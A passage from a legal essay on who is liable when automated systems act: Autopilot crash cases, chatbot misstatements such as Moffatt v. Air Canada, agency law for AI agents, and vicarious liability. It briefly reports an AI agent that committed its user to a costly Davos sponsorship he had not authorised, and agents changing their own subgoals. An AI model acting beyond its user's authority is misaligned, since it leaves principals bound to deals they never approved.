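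The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that Ochoa, the widow of one victim, blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla and thought probation was too lenient. Fortune (2023) reported the restitution in the same week as a recall of more than two million Teslas to fix a defective system for ensuring that drivers pay attention while they use Autopilot. The recall suggests that Tesla, as well as the driver, had neglected supervision, though it does not show that a better system would have saved the two people in the Civic.

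A plea bargain is weak evidence of what the law is, because no court had to rule on whether the machine was driving. The defendants might have argued at trial that it was, but given *Packin* and the later cases, the argument would probably have failed.

### Can people do what the courts demand?

A serious objection to this is that people are bad at supervising machines that usually work. *Collisions involving “Autopilot”-style driver assistance systems* (2019), a summary by the European road safety group ETSC, reports that a two-year Dutch Safety Board study of real crashes found drivers overestimating, misunderstanding and misusing these systems, and disengaging from driving. This is consistent with what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A driver whose car has steered correctly for a thousand hours may stop expecting to have to intervene.

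If ordinary people predictably fail at this, the courts are punishing them for something close to a normal human limitation. The nearest person may then take blame that others deserve, which some scholars call being a "moral crumple zone".

Courts have not really disputed the psychology. They answer that a driver chooses to switch the system on and can switch it off, while the people in other cars have no say. The New Jersey court framed this as a matter of public safety, and the Kansas court repeated the point. When judges make allowance for human weakness, they tend to do it at sentencing. The Swiss court was willing to consider the driver's misplaced trust at that stage, and the Kansas court said that the trial judge might well have heard Baker's evidence as mitigation.

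This answer works well for cruise control. It is less satisfactory for Vasquez, who did not design the job of sitting for hours in a car that usually drove well, watching for rare mistakes. It also leaves open whether a company that sells a hard-to-supervise machine should share the cost when supervision fails. A criminal court trying a driver does not need to decide that, but a civil court may have to.

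### Dividing the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

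McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Insurance Journal reports that the damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The total was about $243 million. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot accident.

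The verdict is consistent with *Packin* because the jury never had to find that Tesla was driving. The plaintiffs relied on strict liability, which in Florida covers inadequate warnings as well as defective products. A driver can be guilty of running a stop sign and still be two-thirds responsible, rather than fully responsible, for the harm.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features:

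- a geofence, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's own lane.

The camera is directly relevant to the supervision test. The plaintiffs said, in effect, that Tesla had sold a car that needed an attentive human and had done too little to ensure that the human paid attention. Their lawyer, Adam Boumel, said that Tesla put Autopilot on the roads "before it was ready and before it was safe".

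Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She held that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, and the appeal is pending.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business associations support Tesla. They stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what was known and feasible when the manufacturer made the product, and they say that none of the three features was standard then. Braking for objects outside the lane might also have caused accidents by stopping cars for hazards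 that were not there. They also argue that a manufacturer does not have to warn people that driving without looking is dangerous.

The brief's point about the accelerator is strong, because McGee was partly driving the car, and badly, rather than only failing to supervise it. Other parts of the brief are less convincing. Under one of Florida's two tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The more obvious it is that drivers get distracted, the easier it is to foresee that a driver using Autopilot will reach for a dropped phone. The second test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Tesla has a better argument here, since the plaintiffs need a design that was reasonable in 2019, not one that merely looks reasonable now. But a feature can be feasible before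 it becomes standard, and companies should not be able to prove that omitting a precaution was reasonable by showing that the whole industry omitted it.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that Florida allows them only for misconduct comparable to criminal manslaughter, and that Tesla followed industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and was less at fault than McGee. It relies heavily on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. If the Eleventh Circuit agreed only with this argument, Tesla would still owe about $42.6 million, and the principle that a driver and a manufacturer can share responsibility would stand.

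### When a statute removes the duty to watch

In *Benavides*, everyone still treated McGee as a driver who should have been watching, but a legislature can change that premise. The Vienna Convention was amended after the Swiss case. Since July 2022, an automated driving system that meets national and international rules can satisfy the convention's requirement that every vehicle have a driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 nearly codifies the supervision test. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car running Autopilot does not meet that definition, however well it steers, because it needs constant monitoring.

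If the government authorises a car as self-driving, the law will treat the person in the driving seat as a "user-in-charge" while the system is on. With some exceptions, he will not be guilty of offences caused by how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. He will remain responsible for things like insurance. If the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, and he does not respond in time, he loses this immunity. He therefore needs to stay awake and sober, though he need not watch the road.

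A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for whether the car keeps driving safely and lawfully. For journeys with no user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi ride, a licensed operator has further duties. But neither company becomes a "driver" in the old sense. If an authorised car speeds, the company does not get penalty points, but the regulator can fine it, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it. An injured person does not have to wait for regulatory or criminal action, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the car's insurer to pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

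The main scheme of the 2024 Act is not yet operating. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to permit small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. In the meantime, a British motorist using ordinary driver assistance has the same duties as Packin.

California allowed driverless taxis before it dealt with their traffic offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. When nobody is in the driver's seat, the state's Vehicle Code defines the operator as the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. This definition works for an owner who sends his car on an errand, but it is little help to a police officer who stops an empty taxi.

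Assembly Bill 1777, a California statute passed in 2024, filled part of the gap when it took effect on 1 July 2026. If a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, the police can issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" rather than an ordinary ticket. The notice matters mainly to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit. For a company with thousands of cars, that is a stronger deterrent than a fine of a few hundred dollars. If every car in the fleet makes the same bad U-turn, the fault is in the software, and only the company can correct it.

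## When a program's words and deals bind the person behind it

The traffic cases depend largely on who should have been watching. But when a program quotes a price, renews an insurance policy or promises a refund, the customer usually wants to know whether the company behind it has to honour it. The law of agency has long answered that question for human representatives. Courts often reach similar answers for programs without treating them as representatives.

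### How a human agent binds a principal

An agency relationship requires both sides' consent and the principal's control over the agent. Hoping to benefit from someone's work is not enough. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a woman sued a website operator and his commercial sponsor after the operator published an email accusing her of owning looted paintings. The sponsor had given the operator $8,000 but had no right to control what he published, so he was not its agent and it was not liable for what he did.

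Once the relationship exists, the agent can bind the principal within the limits of the agent's authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It includes implied authority, because no principal can spell out every step. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an employer who tells her assistant that a document must urgently reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. He probably had authority to do so, since she stressed the urgency and set no price limit.

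Apparent authority protects third parties, who cannot know what the principal told the agent in private. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did. The agent's own assurances are not enough. DeMott illustrates both halves of the rule with two American cases:

- In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man named Albert Arillotta bought old railway cars for scrap and paid with a cheque for about $115,000, which bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given him an email address at its domain. The court held that an email address did not show that he could buy railway cars for the company. Otherwise, even a night watchman with a company address could sign the president's contracts.
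- In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers to perform live so that audiences could compare them with its recordings. It had secretly told its agent to offer only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised the singers unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business. The company had to honour his promises, because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

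Without apparent authority, principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, and sensible people would stop dealing with agents. Principals can also ratify an unauthorised act, and so bind themselves to it, by knowingly accepting its benefits. If a manager discovers that a junior employee ordered a printer without permission and keeps it anyway, the manager cannot easily refuse to pay for it.

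### Why a program is not an agent in law

The Restatement (Third) of Agency requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, but it requires little else of them. DeMott points out that a child can act as an agent and bind an adult principal to a contract that the child could not make for himself. A program may negotiate far better than a child, but agency law treats it as its user's tool because it is not a legal person.

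This usually works against the user. An employer may escape liability when an employee does something wildly unrelated to his job. But a program has no activities separate from the user's, and DeMott explains that a user has no equivalent excuse when a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither the user nor the designer anticipated.

Courts can still ask the questions they ask in agency law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands and permission settings may be evidence of actual authority, and that repeatedly letting an AI agent do a kind of task may imply authority to do it again. A business that puts an AI agent on its website invites customers to treat what the agent tells them as the company's own statements. If the business learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps the money, it may have ratified the deal.

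The two approaches will often lead to the same result. Suppose a hotel instructs its booking program never to charge less than $150 a night, but the program accepts a guest's offer of $90. If a receptionist had accepted the offer, the guest would have argued that the hotel gave her apparent authority by putting her at the desk. With the program, he can argue that the hotel itself accepted. Either argument would probably work at $90, but both would be weaker at $1, because the guest must then suspect a mistake. *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case about two trading programs, deals with that kind of suspicion.

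But if the hotel is not bound, the guest cannot claim against the program instead. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the customer herself, and one who hides that she is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract. A program cannot owe compensation or be a party to a contract, so the guest needs a claim against the hotel, the software company or another person.

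### What the electronic-agent statutes settle

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for American states, addressed the most basic objection to automated contracts. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each action. DeMott notes that the official commentary describes an electronic agent as a machine and the tool of the person using it, so despite the unfortunate name, the drafters did not mean to create a new kind of legal agent.

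The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the state's version of the main rule, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract, for instance if the person freely clicks a button knowing that the program will then complete the sale. Under Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*, other law determines the contract's terms.

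The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent similarly. As Baker McKenzie explains, the act prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, but only if the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

That condition leaves most of the difficult work to the courts. UETA removes the objection that no human was involved at the time, but it doesn't explain when a program's action is attributable to someone. Under its separate section on attribution, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. For an AI agent, this is close to circular, because the parties are arguing about whether to treat the program's act as the user's.

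The commentary treats the program as its user's tool, which works well enough for a shop's own checkout page. That approach is less helpful when a shopper's AI agent runs on another company's servers, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, or when a hacker has taken over her account and ordered 40 televisions. It also does not settle whether a shopper who asked for "something nice for dinner" has agreed to buy a $600 truffle. Frankfurt Kurnit points out another problem for shops, that a consumer whose AI agent clicked "I agree" may not have had notice of the terms. Under UETA, a contract can be formed without anyone reading the terms at the time, but a court may still ask whether the shopper authorised her AI agent to accept that sort of term.

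The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 as a template for national legislation, is more direct. The parties can agree in advance how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew or should have known that the person did not expect it.

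The words about purpose help limit which deals bind a company. A supermarket that uses a program to sell groceries should be bound when it sells them too cheaply. If a customer talks the program into selling the delivery van, it is much less clear that the supermarket used it "for that purpose". But purpose can be vague too, especially if a company advertises its AI agent as able to do almost anything.

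### The insurer whose computer renewed a policy

American courts were binding companies to their computers' output long before these statutes. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated.

Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover and told Dame, State Farm's local agent, about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque to the regional office but did not mention the accident or when he had received the payment. State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident.

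By 6 October, an adjuster and a claims superintendent knew what had happened and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. The company still posted the reinstatement to him on 10 October and did not tell him until 18 November that the policy excluded the accident.

State Farm argued that it had not waived its right to refuse cover. Under Kansas law, waiver meant intentionally giving up a known right with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm said the department that issued the policy learned of the accident only once the payment was in the computer and nobody could remove it. In its view, the computer had made the reinstatement unavoidable, and nobody had intended it.

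Judge Murrah rejected both parts of this argument. A company cannot rely on one department's ignorance of what another knows, so State Farm had the relevant knowledge. The reinstatement was also avoidable. Murrah wrote that "[i]f the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the company conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident.

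The decision doesn't depend on that sentence, although it is often the most memorable part of the case. Murrah explained that a computer follows only the information and directions that people give it, which is a fair description of an insurer's machine in 1969 but doesn't describe a language model well. State Farm lost because its employees left out important facts, failed to stop a letter they had reason to doubt, and then waited more than a month to correct it. An insurer whose staff behaved the same way around an AI agent should lose for the same reasons.

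The finding of *intentional* waiver is harder to defend, because although several people at State Farm knew the facts, none of them seems to have decided to cover the accident. In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, the taxpayer also had an official-looking letter produced by a computer, but he lost because nobody had made such a decision. The outcomes probably differ because the law was protecting different things. The tax statute reserved a power for officials who had actually considered the matter, while an insurer's customers need to be able to trust its letters. Murrah in effect judged State Farm's intention by what it did, as contract law often does, rather than by what any employee was thinking.

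### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) also concerned a company that denied responsibility for its machine's output. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out such claims.

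Moffatt paid full fare for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within a week and did not get it. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said that this in effect made the chatbot responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". Many accounts of the case, including Frankfurt Kurnit's, say that Air Canada itself argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Air Canada's position would have been remarkable even if the chatbot had been human, because companies are routinely liable for what their representatives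 tell customers. Rivers did not need to compare the chatbot with an employee, because it was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for the whole site.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not require a promise. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
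3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

The dispute was over the third and fourth. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the airline had given him no information about what kind of chatbot it was. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another, or to know that the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. This is persuasive, but the linked page helps Air Canada more than he allowed. A passenger who followed the link and saw the contradiction before buying a ticket would have a much weaker claim.

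Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The decision has limited value as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, an employee rather than a lawyer represented the airline, and Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company that produced its terms might have had a contractual defence.

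### A promise that did not count

In a case reported in early 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, appears at first to have taken the opposite view. It held that a chatbot's promise of compensation was not a declaration of intent by the company that provided the chatbot. In Chinese law, as in much of continental Europe, a declaration of intent is the outward expression of a will to create legal rights or duties. Contracts consist of such declarations, so without one the company had promised the user nothing.

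The two decisions mostly answer different questions. Moffatt needed to show only that Air Canada carelessly gave out wrong information on which a customer reasonably relied, not that it intended to grant a late discount. The Hangzhou ruling on declarations of intent concerns whether there was a promise to enforce. A court could hold, without contradiction, that a company's chatbot made no promise on its behalf but that the company is liable for carelessly letting it mislead people.

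The distinction between misrepresentation and a broken promise is less clear in the damages. Damages for misrepresentation should put the victim where he would have been without the false statement, while damages for a broken promise should put him where he would have been if the promise had been kept. Without the chatbot's false statement, Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price. Yet Rivers awarded him the difference between what he paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost, which is almost exactly what he would have received if the chatbot's answer had been a binding promise.

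Reliance distinguishes the cases better. Moffatt bought tickets because of the chatbot's answer. When a chatbot promises someone compensation, he has often done nothing because of the promise, and his only loss is from the original mistake. Context also affects what is reasonable to believe. An airline is the obvious source of information about its own fares, and its customer-service chatbot is there to provide it. A chatbot's offer to pay damages is less reasonable to believe, because companies do not usually let their human customer-service staff make such offers either.

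If Air Canada's chatbot had offered $100,000 to anyone it misled, a sensible passenger would have been suspicious, much as the seller should have been of Arillotta. If a Chinese online shop instead set up its chatbot to settle complaints, and the chatbot offered a customer 200 yuan for a broken kettle, the shop would struggle to explain why the offer was not its own.

The Hangzhou ruling therefore makes sense if it means that the provider had not set up its chatbot to make that kind of promise. A broader reading, that nothing a program generates can be its provider's declaration of intent, would conflict with the American statutes and the UNCITRAL model law. It would also be impractical, because online shops rely on programs to accept orders.

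### When the software company is the agent

Agency law can also apply to the company that supplies a program. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for jobs with Workday's customers. American employment discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, so he argues that Workday is liable as the agent of the employers that rejected him.

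In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California allowed him to pursue this theory. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and moving others forward. The argument depends on what the software does for the employer. A company that sells spreadsheets is not an employer's agent when a manager uses one to sort applicants, because the manager still chooses the sorting rule.

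Workday, a company that agreed to provide a service and can pay damages, can be the employer's agent. Its tools cannot, for the reasons DeMott gives, although Frankfurt Kurnit describes the court as reasoning that the tools could function as one. Claimants typically use agency law to hold a principal liable for what an agent did, but Mobley wants to hold the agent itself liable under a statute written mainly for employers.

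Control may be the weak point in his case. The sponsor in *Batzel* paid for a website but could not control it, so there was no agency. An employer can tell Workday what job it is filling and can stop using the software, but may have little idea how the software ranks people. If that is too little control, a vendor could more easily deny being an agent by making its product more opaque. Lin's emphasis on delegated functions avoids that result. It also better suits the purpose of a discrimination statute, because an employer could otherwise hand its most suspect decisions to a company the statute does not cover.

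The 2024 ruling concerned only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided that Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

### Does agency law suit AI agents?

Some writers would go further and make the program itself a legal agent. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that a sophisticated program is neither a thing nor a tool, and that treating it as its user's legal agent would protect both the user and the people who deal with the program. Courts could then use the large body of settled law on authority. But the statutes and *Moffatt* already protect many third parties, and making the program an agent would add a party that cannot pay.

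Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. Agency law disciplines people because they worry about losing money, their jobs or their liberty, and a program has no such worries. They propose using the law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, such as exceeding authority or concealing whom one is acting for. Their main practical tool is the application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can send requests to another. If someone tells an AI agent to buy two pints of blueberries for at most $4 each, the order goes through only if the shop's system accepts it, and that system could first require the agent to identify its user and prove its spending limit. They argue that such checks could restrain software more reliably than the fear of a lawsuit restrains people.

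This is convincing where the shop cooperates, but an API can check an AI agent's authority only if the agent uses it, and agents do not always do so. Perplexity's Assistant shopped through Amazon's ordinary web pages.

Kolt (2026) finds agency law helpful for identifying problems such as discretion, disloyalty and agents who know more than their principals. He doubts that the usual remedies will work on AI agents that act very fast, at enormous scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl agree that those remedies do not carry over easily, but complain that his alternatives are too vague for an engineer to implement.

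*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, raises the more basic problem that an AI agent doesn't answer only to its user. The company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who built the product all shape its behaviour before the user types anything, and their instructions can override the user's, often for good reasons such as preventing fraud. An AI agent that was loyal only to its user would also help him commit crimes. The paper concludes that the legal agent, if there is one, must be the company providing the service.

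Its examples show that what a company owes a user depends on the relationship between them. Someone who asks an airline's AI agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300 is still just the airline's customer, however helpful the AI agent is. But if a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch a new author's manuscript to publishers, the agency is the author's agent and should answer for what its software tells them. The agency can use its terms of service to narrow its duties, though, and may ask the author to approve each pitch afterwards so that any mistake looks like her own. Ratification requires the principal to know what she is accepting. This gives the author some protection, since someone who clicks "approve" on 300 messages in a minute probably doesn't know what they say.

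Agency law is therefore a better guide to the companies around an AI agent than to the AI agent itself. In an example adapted from Riedl and Desai, a user asks her AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. It buys the item for $450 from a shop that has a deal with the AI agent's provider, although another shop was selling it for $425. If the shop didn't know her instructions, it did nothing wrong, and the purchase was within her limit, so she probably has to pay the $450. Her complaint about the extra $25 is against the provider. A human buyer who secretly favoured that shop would have broken his duty of loyalty to her, but whether the provider owes her that duty may depend on terms of service she has never read.

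## Vicarious liability and why it fits software badly

The shopper who overpaid by $25 had a contract with the company behind her AI agent, but people harmed by an AI agent often have no contract with anyone involved. If a human employee had harmed them, they could usually claim against the employer under vicarious liability, even if the employer was not at fault. Vicarious liability generally does not apply when a company replaces the employee with a program, because it requires a wrongdoer and a program cannot be one.

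### A wrong, a relationship and a connection

A claimant who relies on vicarious liability argues as follows:

1. Somebody other than the defendant wronged the claimant.
2. The wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, or something very like one.
3. The wrong was closely connected with the work that the defendant had authorised.
4. So the defendant must pay for it.

Lord Burrows gave the current English version of this test in the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). In 1990 Mark Sewell, an elder in a Welsh congregation, raped a woman at his house. She and her husband were close friends of the Sewells, and she had gone to talk to Sewell about his depression. The trial judge held the Jehovah's Witnesses liable and awarded her £62,000, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed him.

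The court accepted that the relationship was close enough to employment. Sewell was unpaid, but he did work that the organisation assigned to him and that served its aims, and it could appoint and remove him. However, the connection between that role and his wrongdoing was too weak. The UK Supreme Court explained in its press summary that Sewell was not doing an elder's work at the time and was mainly abusing his position as a friend. The friendship would probably have ended earlier if he had not been an elder, but neither this causal link nor the organisation's greater wealth was enough to make it liable.

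In 2020, the UK Supreme Court decided a claim against Barclays Bank based on the bank's relationship with a doctor. Barclays had sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to his house for medical examinations, and they alleged that he sexually assaulted them. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) reports that he earned a fee for each report and was free to refuse an examination. He was in business for himself, so Barclays was not liable for any assaults he had committed. On the same day, the court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for the actions of an internal auditor who had put its staff's payroll data online. He was an employee and his job had given him the data, but he published it to take revenge on Morrisons.

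The Morrisons case is a modern example of what the English judge Baron Parke called a "frolic of his own" in 1834. A delivery driver who goes a few streets out of his way to buy a sandwich is on a detour, and his employer will probably have to pay if he hits a cyclist. If he takes the van on a Sunday to move a friend's sofa, he is on a frolic, and the cyclist must usually claim against him alone. American courts ask whether the employee was within the "scope of employment". Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee acts outside that scope when he follows an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of his employer.

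### What happens when the worker is a program

Burrows pointed out that in vicarious liability the wrongdoer, not the defendant, owed the claimant a duty. A program owes nobody a duty. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) observe in *Law-Following AI* that the legal system always directs its commands at human beings, even when it protects animals. A program that floods a building has therefore committed no legal wrong, just as a burst pipe has not, so there is no liability for its owner to take over.

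The relationship is easier to establish by analogy. A firm that uses an AI agent usually sets its tasks, profits from its work and can switch it off, which resemble the features Burrows told courts to consider. Sewell was also unpaid, so the AI agent's lack of wages doesn't rule out the analogy. If the firm rents the AI agent from a software company, the comparison is less clear, because that company runs its own business, as the doctor did. Australian courts would probably resist the analogy. They refuse to extend vicarious liability even to human relationships that merely resemble employment, according to *Vicarious Liability in the UK Supreme Court and High Court of Australia*.

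A close connection with the work should often be easy to show too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Whether the deal bound him is a separate question of authority. But if an employee had done the same, nobody would call it a frolic, because the sponsorship was meant to get Heyneman into Davos.

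Yao does liken an AI agent to an employee on a frolic or detour when it changes its own subgoals without checking with the user. The comparison is awkward because a frolic normally serves some purpose of the employee's, such as the auditor's grudge or the driver's favour to a friend, and an AI agent has no personal life to give it such purposes. A court could still treat sufficiently strange behaviour as a frolic. But the user would then escape liability, and the victim would have no employee to sue instead. Yao adds strict product liability, which would at least give the victim a possible claim against the maker.

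English judges seem unlikely to drop the requirement of a wrong soon when the worker is a program, though doing so might well be convenient and vicarious liability has arguably never been very logical. Lord Pearce said in 1965 that the doctrine had grown from "social convenience and rough justice", a line that 1COR QMLR's *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (2023) considers still apt. Judges expanded the doctrine from 2001, largely to deal with the sexual abuse of children, but Burrows saw in the 2020 decisions a concern that it was growing too wide. He also thought that courts could nearly always apply the tests without going back to the policy behind them.

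### The same mistake by a clerk and by an AI agent

Suppose that a firm manages a block of flats above a bookshop. One January, builders are renovating flat 12, and the firm's clerk has to turn off the heating there. He turns it off in flat 21 by mistake, while the owner is abroad. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins £40,000 worth of books. The bookseller has no contract with the firm. She needs to prove that:

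- the clerk owed her a duty to take reasonable care and broke it by not checking the flat number;
- his mistake caused the flood, and this kind of damage was foreseeable;
- he was the firm's employee;
- he made the mistake in the course of his work.

The firm is liable for the clerk's mistake even though it chose him carefully, trained him well and had never known him to confuse two flats.

Suppose that an AI agent controls the heating and makes the same mistake. There is no careless clerk, so the bookseller has to prove that the firm itself was careless. Perhaps it let the AI agent turn off heating in midwinter without asking anyone to confirm the flat, or ignored an earlier mix-up. To find out, she will need the firm's logs and test records, and probably an expert to explain them. The firm may now win the case because of its good record, which was useless as a defence before. If the firm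 tested the AI agent thoroughly, checked a sample of its work every week and found nothing wrong, the court may decide that the firm took reasonable care. The bookseller would then have to bear the loss or find someone else to sue.

The difference may be smaller in practice. A cheap temperature sensor in flat 21 would have warned the firm, and a judge might find that a reasonable firm would have installed one. An employee may also have set up the AI agent carelessly, which would make the firm vicariously liable for him in the ordinary way. But as the firm automates more of its work, it will have fewer employees whose carelessness she can point to. Under a law like California's, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, she would still have to prove fault. A claim against the maker would also be difficult, because Britain's strict liability for defective products does not cover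 damage to a shop's stock.

A court could instead treat the AI agent's act as the firm's own. Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, explains in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that two judges of Australia's High Court separated this idea from vicarious liability in *CCIG Investments v Schokman* (2023). Under this approach, the law attributes only the *act* to the defendant and then asks whether the defendant has broken a duty of its own. It doesn't require a second wrongdoer, and it works well when a rule requires little more than an act, as English libel law generally does. But even if the court held that the firm turned off the heating in flat 21, the bookseller would still have to show that the firm did so carelessly.

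### Proposals for filling the gap

The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper warns that AI may cause harm for which nobody is liable. It raises legal personality for AI systems as a radical possibility but doesn't recommend a solution. Several academics have taken firmer positions.

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, stays closest to the existing doctrine. He would treat a company as an algorithm's employer if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it, and would hold the company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, he argues that companies also answer for their staff because they control them and benefit from their work. Burrows took a similar view of the doctrine's purpose, that whoever benefits from a person's work should bear the risk of the wrongs that person commits in doing it. Under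 Diamantis's proposal, the bookseller could recover her £40,000 about as easily as she could from the clerk's employer, and the firm would gain no legal advantage by replacing the clerk with a program.

The difficulty is deciding when an algorithm has behaved wrongly. If a program confuses flats 12 and 21, we can easily compare it with a person, whom we would call careless for the same mistake. The comparison is much harder when a program makes a mistake that no person would make, or makes one mistake in a million decisions when people make a thousand. A smaller problem is that the proposal may identify two employers, since the firm and the software company could each have substantial control, but English law already allows two organisations to be vicariously liable for the same person. Diamantis's own *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) sets criteria for any model of vicarious liability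 for algorithms and finds that most available models fail.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would rather judge the people who make and use AI. They worry that rules about intention could give users immunity, because present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They would apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anybody was thinking. This could help the investors in the Law Commission's example, who received false statements from an AI system that no employee was checking, because they would no longer have to find an employee who knew about the lies. The bookseller would gain little, because negligence is already an objective standard and her problem is that the firm may have met it. The approach also has a drawback in criminal law, where legislatures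 often reserve the heaviest penalties for people who meant to do harm. A company that was only careless could fairly object to a conviction for fraud.

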